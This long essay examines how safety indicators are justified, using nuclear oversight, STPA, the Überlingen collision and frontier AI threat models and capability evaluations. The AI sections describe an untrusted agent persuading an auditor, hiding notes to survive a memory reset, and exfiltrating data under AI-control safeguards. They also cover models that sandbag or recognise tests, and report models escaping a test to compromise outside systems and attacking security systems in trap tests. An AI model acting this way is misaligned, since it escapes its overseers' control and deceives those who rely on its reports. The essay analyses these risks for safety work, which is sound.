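Even these counts can be small. The failure rate for backup feedwater rested on only eight events, and later steps in the tree have hardly any observations. Minogue warned that an estimate for a late step is increasingly "the product of analytical extrapolation rather than the product of observation", and considered the core damage frequency the least reliable number in the report. A model can have accurate failure rates and still combine them wrongly, so comparing complete risk assessments with each other or with the later accident record is a separate test.

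Minogue also argued that the precursor estimate and the published risk assessments were "not inconsistent" once the three big events were removed, on the assumption that plants had fixed their causes. Removing those events is fair when predicting future risk, if the fixes worked, but it discards the most useful evidence for checking the models. Minogue acknowledged that the risk assessments dealt poorly with the kind of operator error that occurred at Three Mile Island, and that Rancho Seco was arguably a new class of accident that no assessment had covered.

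### The path that was missing at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the Japanese grid. The three running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami of about 14 metres, more than twice the height the plant's owner had planned for, flooded the generators and the electrical switchgear, and the cores of those three reactors melted.

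A loss of the grid followed by the loss of every diesel was a standard sequence in risk assessments, but the core damage estimates for Fukushima covered faults inside the plant and left out tsunamis as a cause. In the diesel example, likewise, the event tree includes the sequence, but the 1 per cent chance of losing both generators takes no account of seawater. Good indicators would not have helped, because scrams had no bearing on the height of the sea wall and the diesels would have passed a test that morning.

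David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, had already objected in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000) that risk assessments covered only damage to the core, although the spent fuel in a plant's storage pools is also a serious hazard. Travers reports that nobody had done a probabilistic risk assessment of sabotage, so the staff assumed that an attempt was unlikely and set the thresholds for security equipment by professional judgement.

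Practitioners can answer that a missing cause is a reason to extend the model, and that precursors can show where to extend it. For example, a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France in 1999, more than a decade before Fukushima. Minogue believed that most precursors follow predictable sequences, but that no one can expect to foresee every way equipment might fail.

Their stronger argument is that the colour thresholds depend on changes in risk. If tsunamis add the same amount to core damage frequency whether a plant has two scrams a year or seven, that amount cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. The scram threshold can therefore be correct even if the model omits an accident path. But a green rating is then not evidence that the plant is safe, because the omitted path may account for most of the risk.

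The NRC's technical basis for the indicators warns that some serious events may come with little or no sign of declining performance, and it relies on inspectors to cover what the indicators miss. That makes it awkward for the agency to cite improving numbers in support of fewer inspections, as King (2026) does in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. The paper reports that precursors have fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000 and that scrams have roughly halved. The Commission agreed to fewer inspections on 25 March 2026. Together with other changes, some still only proposed at the time, the decision cuts routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

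The trends are evidence that plants have fewer of the problems in the models. King also kept every area of inspection and at least two resident inspectors at each site. But fewer scrams cannot show that inspectors have less to find outside the models. The ratings also no longer distinguish many plants from one another. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025. In September 2026, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety.

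## How do systems-theoretic models justify an indicator?

The nuclear indicators mostly count things that go wrong, such as scrams and safety system failures. But accidents can also happen when every part works as specified. As NASA's Mars Polar Lander approached the planet in 1999, its legs unfolded, and the movement triggered a false signal from the touchdown sensors. The software then shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on hazard analysis, explain that the false signal was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The legs, sensors and software all met their specifications, so tracking their failure rates would not have revealed the danger.

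STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, with a broken part as one possible cause among several. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) uses the model to derive indicators that warn when an assumption made by the designers no longer holds.

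### Accidents as a problem of control

In STAMP, safety depends on constraints, such as keeping the pressure in a well within limits or keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. Controllers enforce these constraints, and they can be people, computer programs, companies or regulators. Each controller acts on the thing it controls, receives feedback about the result, and has a process model, which is its picture of that thing's current state. An accident happens when the controllers together fail to enforce a constraint.

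Process models often go wrong because feedback is missing. Leveson writes that the operators at Texas City believed the liquid was below its limit, and that the equipment had no sensors above the maximum fill level. On the Deepwater Horizon, BP's local manager believed the cement had sealed the well, and therefore ordered the crew to remove the heavy drilling mud. A bow-tie shows the cement and the mud as separate barriers, whereas in STAMP the false belief about the cement explains why the manager had the mud removed.

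### The four steps of STPA

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. Air traffic control illustrates its four steps well because two controllers can give a pilot orders. One is the air traffic controller on the ground. The other is TCAS, a collision avoidance device in the cockpit that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close.

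1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to avoid, such as deaths. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions, such as two aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow. Turning the hazard round gives the constraint, which is that aircraft must keep the minimum distance.
2. Draw the control structure. The controller on the ground instructs the pilots and gets feedback from radar and radio. TCAS also instructs the pilots, and the airline trains them in how to respond to both.
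3. Find the unsafe control actions. For every action in the diagram, the analyst asks whether it would be hazardous to leave it out, to take it at all, to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out causal scenarios. The analyst asks why a controller might take each unsafe action, and why people or equipment might fail to carry out a safe one.

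Analysts record which hazard each unsafe action could cause and which loss could follow. An engineer can therefore trace the argument, which contains no probabilities, from a small observation such as a blank display to the deaths that monitoring it is supposed to help prevent.

### Indicators that check assumptions

Engineers use the scenarios to design safeguards, and every safeguard works only under certain assumptions. For example, the designers of TCAS assumed that traffic might reach a density of 24 aircraft within five nautical miles by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on that figure, so engineers would have to redo them if traffic exceeded it.

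Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak, and that someone must act to prevent an accident. The idea comes from a planning method that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised for the US Army. The assumptions are of three kinds:

- The designers' original models were correct.
- People build, operate and maintain the system as the designers expected.
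- Later changes in the system or its surroundings do not undo the first two.

Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company that failed to check an assumption of the third kind. In the 1970s its engineers judged that a catalyst was inert and could not contribute to an accident. The catalyst changed in composition and manufacture over the years and was involved in two explosions at the company's plants. The engineers who designed the next plant still treated it as inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too.

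To prevent this, Leveson recommends recording each indicator's assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it no longer holds. For example, after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA set up an independent technical authority to judge safety questions separately from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Engineers might start working around the authority if its approvals took too long, so the indicator is the time it takes to approve a request. If that time rises significantly, someone reviews the cause and changes the process. This reasoning justifies the indicator without evidence that slow approvals correlate with shuttle losses.

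Most assumptions do not need constant measurement. A shaping action helps keep an assumption true. A drying agent in a tank, for example, supports the assumption that the metal will not corrode. A hedging action, such as installing an automatic shutdown system, prepares for the assumption to fail. A signpost is a foreseeable change, such as a plan to let aircraft fly closer together, that triggers a new check. Managers rely on audits, surveys and recorded data for changes that nobody foresaw.

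A broken assumption shows only that one of the reasons for believing the system safe no longer applies, whereas crossing a nuclear threshold is meant to show that accidents will become more frequent by some known amount. The first claim is weaker but easier to defend. It can still lead to false alarms, because the designers may have allowed a margin or another safeguard may compensate.

### The collision at Überlingen

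On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to the German accident bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004).

A centre in Zurich was controlling both aircraft. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot objected that TCAS "says 'climb'", but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended until they collided.

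According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the controller was working alone at two screens about ten feet apart. He had to keep moving between them because another aircraft had unexpectedly arrived, bound for a nearby airport. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that warns of conflicts and the main telephone line, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger called Zurich three times without getting through. When the Boeing's pilots radioed that they were descending, the Zurich controller was busy with the other aircraft.

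In STPA's terms, the controller's order to the Tupolev came too late for him to ensure the required distance. His process model was also inaccurate because he did not know what TCAS had instructed the two crews to do. The designers of TCAS had found no practical way to send its instructions to the ground automatically, so they relied on the pilots to report them. The two TCAS units gave compatible instructions, and the FAA reports that both crews followed the procedures their airlines had taught them.

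Leveson identifies several assumptions that did not hold that night. The last column of the table below lists a possible way someone could have checked each one.

| Assumption | What was known about it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers are at work at night | Managers had tolerated one working alone for years | Visit the control room unannounced |
| Airlines train pilots to put TCAS first | Untrue at the Tupolev's airline for a long time | Read the manuals and training records |
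| Pilots obey TCAS when a controller contradicts it | Unknown, because nobody had checked | Review recordings of earlier TCAS alerts |
| Controllers know when maintenance disables an alert | Untrue that night | Audit what staff tell controllers before maintenance starts |

(The sources disagree about the last row. Leveson writes that maintenance had disabled the audible alert. In the FAA's account it was the visual one, and its timeline has an audible alert 32 seconds before the collision.)

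The second check would have been the easiest. The Tu-154M's operations manual described controllers' instructions as "the most important tool" and TCAS as an additional one. Anyone who compared that description with the designers' assumption would have found the conflict without waiting for a near miss.

Training pilots to obey TCAS is a shaping action, and TCAS is a hedge against a controller who fails to keep aircraft apart. The maintenance would have made a good signpost, because managers knew about it in advance and could have required a second controller to stay at the screens until the work was finished.

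The case also shows a limit of the scheme. The BFU found that the Swiss company's management had tolerated the single night controller for years. Managers would therefore have learned nothing new from an indicator that reported the practice, and nobody was obliged to act on it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the company, Skyguide, later accepted that it had not been operating its safety management system properly. To make sure someone acts, Leveson wants managers to agree on the action before the assumption fails, and suggests giving the responsibility to people outside the project.

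Second, Leveson selected these assumptions after the collision. TCAS depends on many others, including that every aircraft has a working transponder and that pilots switch the device on before take-off. The accident shows that the broken assumptions mattered and that people could have checked them, but not that an analyst in 2001 would have ranked them highest.

### Whether an assumption could fail

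Nobody can check every assumption, so an indicator programme needs a way to choose among them. Leveson asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how probable the failure is.

One reason is that probability estimates for new technology can be badly wrong. The lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787 were expected to malfunction once in 10 million flight hours, but they malfunctioned twice in the first 52,000, almost 400 times the expected rate. The probability that people will change their habits or that software will issue a wrong command is even harder to estimate.

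The other reason is that engineers usually give each hazard a likelihood early in a project and may drop those rated unlikely before anyone has studied how they could happen. People also tend to judge an event improbable when they cannot think of a way for it to occur. Leveson reports investigating many accidents that came from hazards dismissed this way. In STPA, the analyst first works out the scenarios that could lead to a hazard.

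Leveson accepts that it is reasonable to object that "plausible" just means "likely enough", but replies that judging plausibility leaves less room for error than estimating a probability. An engineer who must choose between possible and impossible has fewer ways to be wrong than one who must give a figure such as 0.00000035.

The reply works for deciding what to put on the list. Suppose an assumption has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year and an engineer estimates 1 in 10,000. A programme that ranks assumptions by probability will give this one far too little attention, but one that uses the yes-or-no question will still list it. But the answer to that question is the same for an assumption with a 1 in 10 chance of failing and one with a 1 in a million chance. Leveson ranks indicators by the severity of the hazard, which does not help if both failures could end in a collision. A manager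 with one inspector would then have to consider likelihood to decide where to send that person first.

Even the line between possible and impossible depends partly on likelihood. Leveson allows engineers to ignore the chance that a meteorite will hit an aircraft, because none ever has and nothing has changed to make it more likely. The owner of a nuclear plant that had never seen a large tsunami could have made the same argument from past frequency. The objection is therefore right in principle, but in practice Leveson's question still makes it harder to dismiss a danger because of a probability estimate that nobody can support.

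### What the counts show

The most detailed trial of STPA for finding warning signs took place at a waterworks in Cork that served 120,000 people. It used EWaSAP (Early Warning Sign Analysis based on STPA), which Ioannis Dokas and colleagues developed. For each flaw that STPA finds, the analyst also asks what someone could observe if the flaw were present, who or what could observe it, and whom the observer should tell. The Irish EPA's *Supporting the Concept of Early Warning Analysis* describes the trial in full.

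The hazard was that the chlorination process could not disinfect the water. A manager supervised a supply unit that adjusted the chlorine gas pressure according to a sensor, which measured how much chlorine remained in the water. One possible flaw was a dirty sensor, which would give the unit wrong readings. Signs of this included grey or dark spots on the sensor and a visual inspection dating from six months earlier. Other signs in the analysis were an alarm that did not sound when gas pressure had been low for 20 minutes, an installer who was not on the authorised list, and records of the manager working extra hours.

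The method produced 43 signs, 37 of which were new to the plant's safety management system. Managers and staff judged 14 important enough to add.

These figures are less impressive than they look. At least three signs, including a testing interval of more than six months, appear twice in the list under different flaws. In discussions with the researchers, the staff confirmed all 43 as genuine because they already used them tacitly in their work, so the 37 were new only to the written system. Writing them down is still useful because experienced staff leave and auditors cannot inspect tacit knowledge. The staff chose the 14 by judging their potential effect on water treatment, and the EPA gives no figures for disinfection failures before and after the trial.

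The same project tested a web-based system for sharing warnings at another Irish waterworks. Participants used it less and less over the six-month trial, and suggested rewarding prompt reports. Some of the experts consulted also worried that a court might use the records after a disease outbreak. Both reactions matter for any list of indicators, because a warning sign can trigger action only if someone reports it.

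The figures from NASA are even harder to interpret. Just before the loss of Columbia, the shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, and Leveson writes that none of them helped to predict the accident or revealed the programme's drift towards higher risk. An early version of Leveson's method, applied to the new technical authority, produced a list of 250 risks. Most of these did not need continual assessment because shaping and hedging actions could deal with them.

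Leveson compares the two numbers to show that the method is feasible, and an organisation that already collects 600 metrics can manage 250 risks. But the numbers count different things, and one risk may need several metrics or none. The 250 risks also concern a management structure, while the 600 metrics came from the whole shuttle programme. The comparison does not show that the shorter list would have given warning of the Columbia accident.

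Later events at the authority are more useful evidence. Leveson had warned that the financial and political pressures behind the accident still existed, and had advised managers to check the assumptions on which the authority depended. Leveson and Thomas report that the US Government Accountability Office later documented the erosion of the authority's independence. This is the kind of weakness the analysis was looking for, so it gives some support to one link in the model. A sceptic could reply that anyone familiar with large organisations would have made the same prediction.

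Leveson and Thomas also write that, in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more. This too is a count of the method's output. A longer list may include the scenario that matters, but it may also make that scenario harder to notice. Researchers have run experiments on how reliably people apply STPA, which is a separate question.

A pilot study at Google comes closest to comparing the method with real incidents. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". However, the estimate depends on hindsight, and Thomas, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. None of these results is evidence that a site using assumption-based indicators has had fewer accidents. Leveson calls the experience with TCAS anecdotal and asks for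 more careful evaluations.

### An AI agent inside a company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to the most advanced AI systems and cites the pilot study at Google as one of its precedents. It analyses an imaginary AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent can read and change the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The scenario comes from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch concerns "AI control", meaning safeguards that should prevent harm even if the AI is trying to cause it.

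Mylius studied one of six losses, the theft of intellectual property, and one of 18 hazards, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. The controllers include a weaker AI model that checks the agent's work, a human auditor who reviews suspicious cases, software that passes tasks between them, and a team that can shut the agent down. Mylius explored four of the many unsafe control actions: the team delays a shutdown, a reset fails to clear the agent's memory, the auditor approves malicious work, and the agent hides notes in the company's files to read after a reset.

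The causes are of several types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Human | The agent persuades the auditor that malicious work is safe |
| Organisational | Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers resist |
| Operational | Pressure to finish research conflicts with the security rules |
| Technical | A software bug makes the memory reset ineffective |
| Feedback | Nothing confirms that the reset has worked |

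Mylius does not turn these causes into indicators, but Leveson's scheme makes that step easy. The company assumes that its team will stop the agent promptly. It could check this with unannounced drills, record how long each shutdown takes, and decide in advance to suspend the agent if the team is too slow.

Mylius proposes using STPA to check the coverage of AI companies' existing tools. One of these is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a company commits to stronger safeguards. If a scenario depends on what a model can do, the company may need a threshold for that ability and a test of whether the model has reached it. The scenario with the auditor, for instance, depends on how persuasive the agent is. The safeguards as a whole also depend on the assumption that the weaker model is incapable of scheming, which a test of that model would check.

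The analysis also identifies causes that tests of the agent's abilities would not reveal, such as security staff lacking the authority to switch it off. A company that relied only on capability thresholds would have no indicator for this lack of authority, even though it could let an attempted theft succeed.

The study is a demonstration on paper. The safety case it checks was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was not a hard test. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and recommends that companies try STPA on a real system and compare the results with the hazards they already know about. The analysis covers only the period after the company starts using the agent, so it leaves out mistakes in how the company developed and tested the safeguards. The 18 hazards come from a threat model, an account of how someone or something could cause the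 harm, which Mylius assumes the company already has. STPA can show how the company might lose control of those hazards, but if the threat model omits a danger, the analysis is likely to omit it too.

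## How do threat models justify tests of dangerous AI capabilities?

AI companies run capability evaluations, which test new models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers or guiding someone through the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. An evaluation's score becomes a risk indicator only when someone can explain how the tested ability would lead to harm. That explanation is the threat model, which Mylius took as given. It serves the same purpose as a bow-tie diagram for a refinery, except that the danger comes from a person trying to cause harm or from the AI system itself.

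### The chain from score to harm

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, describe a threat to critical infrastructure in which an AI model helps a technical person who is not a security expert to find and exploit flaws in software. With a water company as the target, the chain from test to harm runs like this:

1. The model solves a certain share of a set of hacking exercises.
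2. It can find and exploit flaws in real software.
3. With its help, the non-expert performs as well as someone with security training.
4. The non-expert completes a harmful step, such as taking control of the company's pumps.
5. People lose their water supply or fall ill.

The test measures only the model's score on the exercises, and the later steps in the threat model are inferred. Real software may be messier than the exercises, the non-expert may misunderstand the model's advice, the company may notice the intrusion, and its staff may be able to run the pumps by hand.

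The help in step 3 is called uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's success at a task over what they would manage without it. The size of the uplift depends on which other tools the person is assumed to have. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers compare a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023 for novel biological and chemical weapons. A fixed date matters because models improve in small steps. If a company compared each model only with the one before, every release could show little uplift while the total grew large.

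When an AI system causes harm itself instead of helping a person do so, step 3 becomes an action by the system, and the threat model must explain why the system would take that action as well as whether it could. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models escaped the limits of an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had told them to target it.

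When the attacker is human, an analyst can narrow down the possible routes to harm by asking what a criminal group knows, what it can afford and what similar groups have tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this gives evaluators a clear standard, to find every route that the attackers could find. When a model acts by itself, evaluators have to match the model's ability to find routes, and it may notice some that no human would. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genetic data might spot biological threats that people miss.

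### What failure and success each show

People draw two different conclusions from capability tests. When a model fails, they infer safety:

- The harm requires success at this task.
- The model cannot do the task.
- So the model cannot enable the harm.

When a model succeeds, they infer danger:

- Success at this task, together with what the actor already has, is enough for the harm.
- The model can do the task.
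- So the model can enable the harm.

Evaluators can rarely run the dangerous task, so they use a safe or simplified substitute, called a proxy task. Failing the proxy task supports a conclusion of safety only if the ability it tests is necessary for the harm, and passing it supports a conclusion of danger only if that ability is nearly sufficient for the harm.

Few test tasks are both necessary and sufficient for causing harm. A model that answers every question about nuclear weapons correctly still cannot supply the fissile material. OpenAI cites this barrier and the secrecy of the subject as reasons for moving nuclear risks to a list for further research. Conversely, a model that took over a well-defended network by itself would plainly be dangerous, but one that failed might still help a person to do it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets newer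 AI laws, acknowledges part of this problem by stating that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

Failing a capability test does not show that a model is safe if there is even one route to an attack that the evaluators did not foresee. Suppose evaluators test whether a model can discover unknown software flaws, reasoning that an attacker needs a flaw to get in, and the model fails. An attacker could still look up a published flaw that the water company has not yet repaired, and use the model only to exploit it. This attack does not require discovering a flaw, so the low score has no bearing on it. The evaluators can add a test of exploitation, but another attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password. Each new test covers one more known route, and a model could fail all of them and still be useful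 on a route that nobody has considered.

A model can also fail a test because the evaluators did not bring out its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5 per cent of one type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and 100 per cent with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. OpenAI likewise treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Failure is still some evidence that attackers could not misuse the model for the same task, if the evaluators tried harder than attackers could and had better access to the model.

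OpenAI's tests of a model called Astra required unusually little inference from the results to the danger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it attacked a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

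Attacking the browser tested the ability in the threshold almost directly, because the threshold describes breaking into hardened software. But a model that has this ability does not necessarily cause harm. OpenAI still planned to release Astra, because it judged that its safeguards would keep attackers from using the ability and the model from misusing it. A test of hacking skill cannot support that judgement, which is about later steps in the causal chain.

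Tests of what a model tends to do can also give good evidence of a problem but weaker evidence of safety. OpenAI set traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's clean record doesn't establish that it is safe because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a sophisticated model might recognise a trap and behave differently elsewhere.

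### A template for arguing inability

Goemans and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI or the British government's AI Safety Institute, wrote a safety case template for developers who want to argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because, even without safeguards, it lacks the ability to create such a risk. In 2024, developers already relied mostly on this argument, often without stating it. Safety cases have long been used in other industries. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

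The developer starts with the claim about cyber risk and keeps breaking it into smaller claims until test results can support them. At each step, the developer must also argue that the smaller claims leave out nothing important, and record reasons the argument might fail, called "defeaters".

The developer first divides attacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. Experts can list the conventional attacks as risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. The developer must test at least the easiest of these, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. To assess the threat from non-experts, the developer uses two sets of "capture the flag" exercises as proxy tasks, one for discovering flaws and one for exploiting them. In these exercises, the solver must find a hidden piece of text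 in a computer system. To set the pass mark, the developer measures how non-experts and apprentices in cybersecurity score without the AI model. The model passes if it does not raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The risk models include the easiest attacks | Review by outside experts or government | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
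| A model that fails the exercises cannot help with the real attack | Experiments with people at each skill level, expert estimates | Developers pick tasks that their model does badly |
| The ways of testing match how attackers would use the model | Expert review | A skilled attacker builds an agent that is more capable than the chatbot |
| Evaluators got the model's best performance | Records of their methods, extra training on the task | Attackers have better training data, or the model underperforms deliberately |

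The second row relies on proxy tasks, which Goemans and colleagues define as tasks on which performance correlates with the real ability. They also require that failing a proxy task should imply that the threat is of no concern. A correlation cannot support that implication, just as the correlation between height and success at basketball does not imply that every short player is bad. The developer therefore needs a reason to think that the attack cannot succeed without the skills the tasks test. Experiments with human volunteers supply only part of that reason, and volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

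Testing the easiest attacks first makes sense if the same tasks are difficult for models and people. A model with uneven abilities could fail at a basic attack and still help with an advanced one. This matters less for misuse by a beginner, who must carry out every step the model cannot, than for misuse by an expert who needs help with only one step.

Novel attacks are a larger gap. Dividing attacks into conventional and novel covers every attack by definition, but nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has imagined. For novel attacks, the safety case therefore depends on a quick response instead of the model's inability to help with an attack. The developer promises to watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may do its damage before anyone reacts, that the company has strong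 commercial reasons not to withdraw a model, and that nobody can recall a model whose files are public.

The template also assumes, without evidence, that it covers every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every main reason for poor performance in tests. It treats each claim as either true or false, but if five claims in a row each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has only a 59 per cent chance of being true. The paper presents the template as a proof of concept and calls uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases.

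An explicit argument is still much easier to criticise than a table of scores, because a sceptic can point to the claim that fails. In 2024, for example, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of underperforming on purpose, but that claim is already dated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

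### Which assumptions can anyone justify?

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind tests of dangerous capabilities and assesses which ones developers could defend. Three are about existing models, and the rest are about future ones. Developers try to anticipate the dangers of future models by testing for precursors, which are simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones.

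| Assumption | For misuse by people | For AI acting by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers every relevant route | May be justifiable | Much harder |
| The proxy task is necessary for the harm | Potentially justifiable | Unclear how |
| Evaluators draw out enough of the model's ability | May be justifiable | Unclear how |
| The threat model covers routes open to the next model | May be justifiable, but not yet | Not feasible |
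| The dangerous ability cannot appear without its precursors | Not at present | Not at present |
| The gap between them is long enough to react | Not at present | Not at present |
| Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | May be feasible | May be feasible |
| Forecasts of future abilities are accurate | No track record yet | No track record yet |

(Two more assumptions repeat the second and third rows for tests of precursors.)

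The entries for misuse depend on evaluators having an advantage over attackers. Evaluators can test a version of the model without safety training and train it further on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage disappears if the company publishes the model's files or someone steals them, so an argument based on test scores can depend on the company's computer security.

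A precursor is a leading indicator of a dangerous ability, which is itself an indicator of harm. Barnett and Thiergart report that the first versions of Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both explicitly relied on a safety buffer between the precursor and the dangerous ability. For example, a model will probably be able to write simple programs before it can hide a back door in a complicated one. But if a single improvement in training produced both abilities, the precursor would give no warning. Forecasts of ability can at least be checked against outcomes, because developers can test each new model to see whether the last forecast was right. But Barnett and Thiergart doubt that there will be enough generations of models to build a record before models become dangerous.

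They conclude that regulators should require developers to publish their assumptions and justifications, as far as is safe, and have outside experts assess them. Development should stop if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions should hold with very high probability.

Barnett and Thiergart believe nobody can currently meet this standard for AI acting by itself, so the rule would halt the development of any model that might be dangerous in that way. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on who should bear the burden of proof. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one company paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could become less safe. This is a serious objection to one company pausing alone, but Barnett and Thiergart propose regulation, which could bind competitors too. The objection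 applies to their proposal only where the regulator has no authority over some companies.

When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, it sometimes treated the model as if it had and applied the stronger safeguards. The company then no longer needs to treat the model's failure on capability tests as evidence of safety, but it does need evidence that the safeguards work. That evidence is easier to obtain for misuse than for AI acting by itself, because safeguards against AI acting by itself must withstand a model whose full abilities the evaluators may not know.

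### What companies and regulators ask of a threat model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a causal account the condition for tracking a danger at all. The company tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- It is possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
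- The harm would not have been possible in the same form with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly remedy it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. Each area has a threat model that sets its thresholds, and an internal advisory group approves that threat model. The tests for biological weapons follow five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release. An AI model's failure at one stage is reassuring only if an attacker would need help at that stage.

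The first criterion is rightly easy to meet, since one plausible pathway is enough reason to start testing for a danger. But because it requires only one pathway, meeting it does not justify concluding from the tests that a model is safe. For that, OpenAI would need to have considered all the important pathways.

The drawback of requiring a test is that a danger can be real before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI does not track a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, partly because the threat model is not mature enough. It keeps this and several similar dangers on its research list, which commits it to developing the threat models further.

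OpenAI used this framework for Astra in September 2026, but had already announced plans to revise it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that recent progress required a broader approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed that September and proposes that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any training run that uses reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, on the most advanced models. This would address Barnett and Thiergart's concern that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal use, before any pre-release test.

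Anthropic relies less on tests chosen in advance. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report explains what Anthropic's threat models are and how it chose them, what evidence it has about each AI model's abilities and behaviour, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains.

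In the August report, Anthropic applies this approach to misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Its argument consists of eight claims, only one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Another is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic therefore has to argue that its threat modeling is complete, much as Barnett and Thiergart recommended, and outside reviewers can challenge that argument.

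OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company assesses risk under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and also covers a Californian law on advanced AI. To meet these rules, OpenAI develops risk scenarios and threat models, uses risk modelling to decide how to evaluate the risks before release, and tests the specific threats it has identified. It also estimates the probability and severity of most of the risks. It then records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Leveson recommends a similar record for every indicator.

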